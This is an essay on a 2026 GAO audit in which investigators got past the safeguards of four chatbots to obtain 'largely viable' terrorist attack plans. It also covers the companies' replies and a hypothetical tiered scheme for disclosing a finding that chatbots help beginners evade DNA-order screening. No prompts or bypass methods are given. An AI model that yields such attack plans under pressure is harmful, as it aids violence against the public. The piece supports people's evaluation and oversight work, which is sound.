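In spring 2026 GAO investigators secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan a terrorist attack, and they released the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk (2026), they chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a bombing and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Every chatbot refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

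GAO published that conclusion and a general account of each test. It withheld the prompts, the methods for bypassing the safeguards and the name of the chatbot that produced each result. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO withheld these details because they could help others repeat the experiments.

The public learned that the danger exists, but not how large it is. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that GAO ran one test per chatbot. If each test had only a 50 per cent chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The tests also had no comparison group using ordinary internet searches. The chatbots added almost nothing if such a group would have needed 13 hours, but a great deal if it would have needed several weeks.

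GAO accepted many of these limits. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the chatbots. It also accepted that a controlled comparison would have been useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its task. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match the scheduled event. The investigators did not test every instruction, and changed some of their checks for safety reasons.

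| Company | Main reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could not verify the findings, and the test did not measure uplift |
| Google | GAO had tested earlier models, and newer ones had improved |
| OpenAI | The report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own, and a newer model refused more often |
| SpaceXAI | It had strengthened its safeguards, and treats paid US accounts like those GAO used as lower risk |

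OpenAI based its claim about the newer model on its own test, in which it sent GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 responses. GAO did not check the result. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says the company asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards.

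That request shows where GAO may have withheld too much. Hiding the prompts from the public makes sense, but each company needs the ones that worked on its own product. GAO could also give the full set to an independent laboratory, which could repeat the tests with more people, add a comparison group without chatbots, and publish both groups' success rates.

Still, the audit compares well with the government's handling of Fable 5 in June. GAO answers to Congress and didn't need the companies' permission. It described its method in general terms, printed the companies' objections and accepted some of them. Readers can judge roughly how far to trust its conclusion that all four safeguards failed at least once. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the audit, plans to hold hearings on AI safety when she becomes chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January. She could ask GAO to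 arrange the larger trial.

### One finding at five levels

Suppose a university laboratory asks beginners to get a worrying order past a simulated version of the checks that DNA sellers use. Thirty of 100 succeed with a chatbot and five of 100 without it. The national academy of sciences appoints a review committee with a virologist, a computer security specialist, a public health official and a member with a security clearance. Neither the laboratory nor the chatbot's developer has a say in who sits on it. The committee might divide the finding like this:

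| Level | Who receives it | Who can contest the decision | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the chatbot can help people get past the checks | Everyone, after DNA sellers have had two weeks' notice | Anyone | When a new test changes the answer |
| Size: 30 per cent succeed with it, 5 per cent without | Everyone, at the same time | Anyone | After a second laboratory repeats the test |
| Outline: which type of check fails | DNA sellers, the developer and health officials | Recipients who want to share it, and anyone refused access | After six months, or once sellers have repaired the check |
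| Method: the prompts and the successful orders | The developer, the makers of the screening software and the second laboratory | The developer, and researchers refused access | Every year |
| Capability: a copy of the chatbot without safeguards | The developer and one secure testing centre | Researchers refused access, and the testing centre | Every year, and with each new version |

Because the developer has the prompts, it can object specifically that the laboratory tested an old version. The second laboratory then tests the new version, and this time 12 of 100 beginners succeed with the chatbot. The committee adds the figure to the public summary, so readers can see that the original finding was right about the old version and that the danger has since fallen.

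A virologist in Nairobi asks for the method, and the committee turns her down, mainly because none of its members knows her university. She appeals to a second committee with entirely different members. It gives her access provided she works on a secure computer system, and the public log records that the first decision was overturned.

After six months the outline is due for release, but an intelligence agency asks for a delay because it believes a hostile group is looking for this weakness. Only the cleared member can read the agency's report. She tells the others that it seems credible but relies on one source, and they extend the restriction for three months. They record in the log that the extension depends on classified evidence and when it ends. Neither the public nor most of the committee can check the source. If the agency wants another three months, it will have to persuade a different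 cleared reviewer, and both requests will appear in the log.
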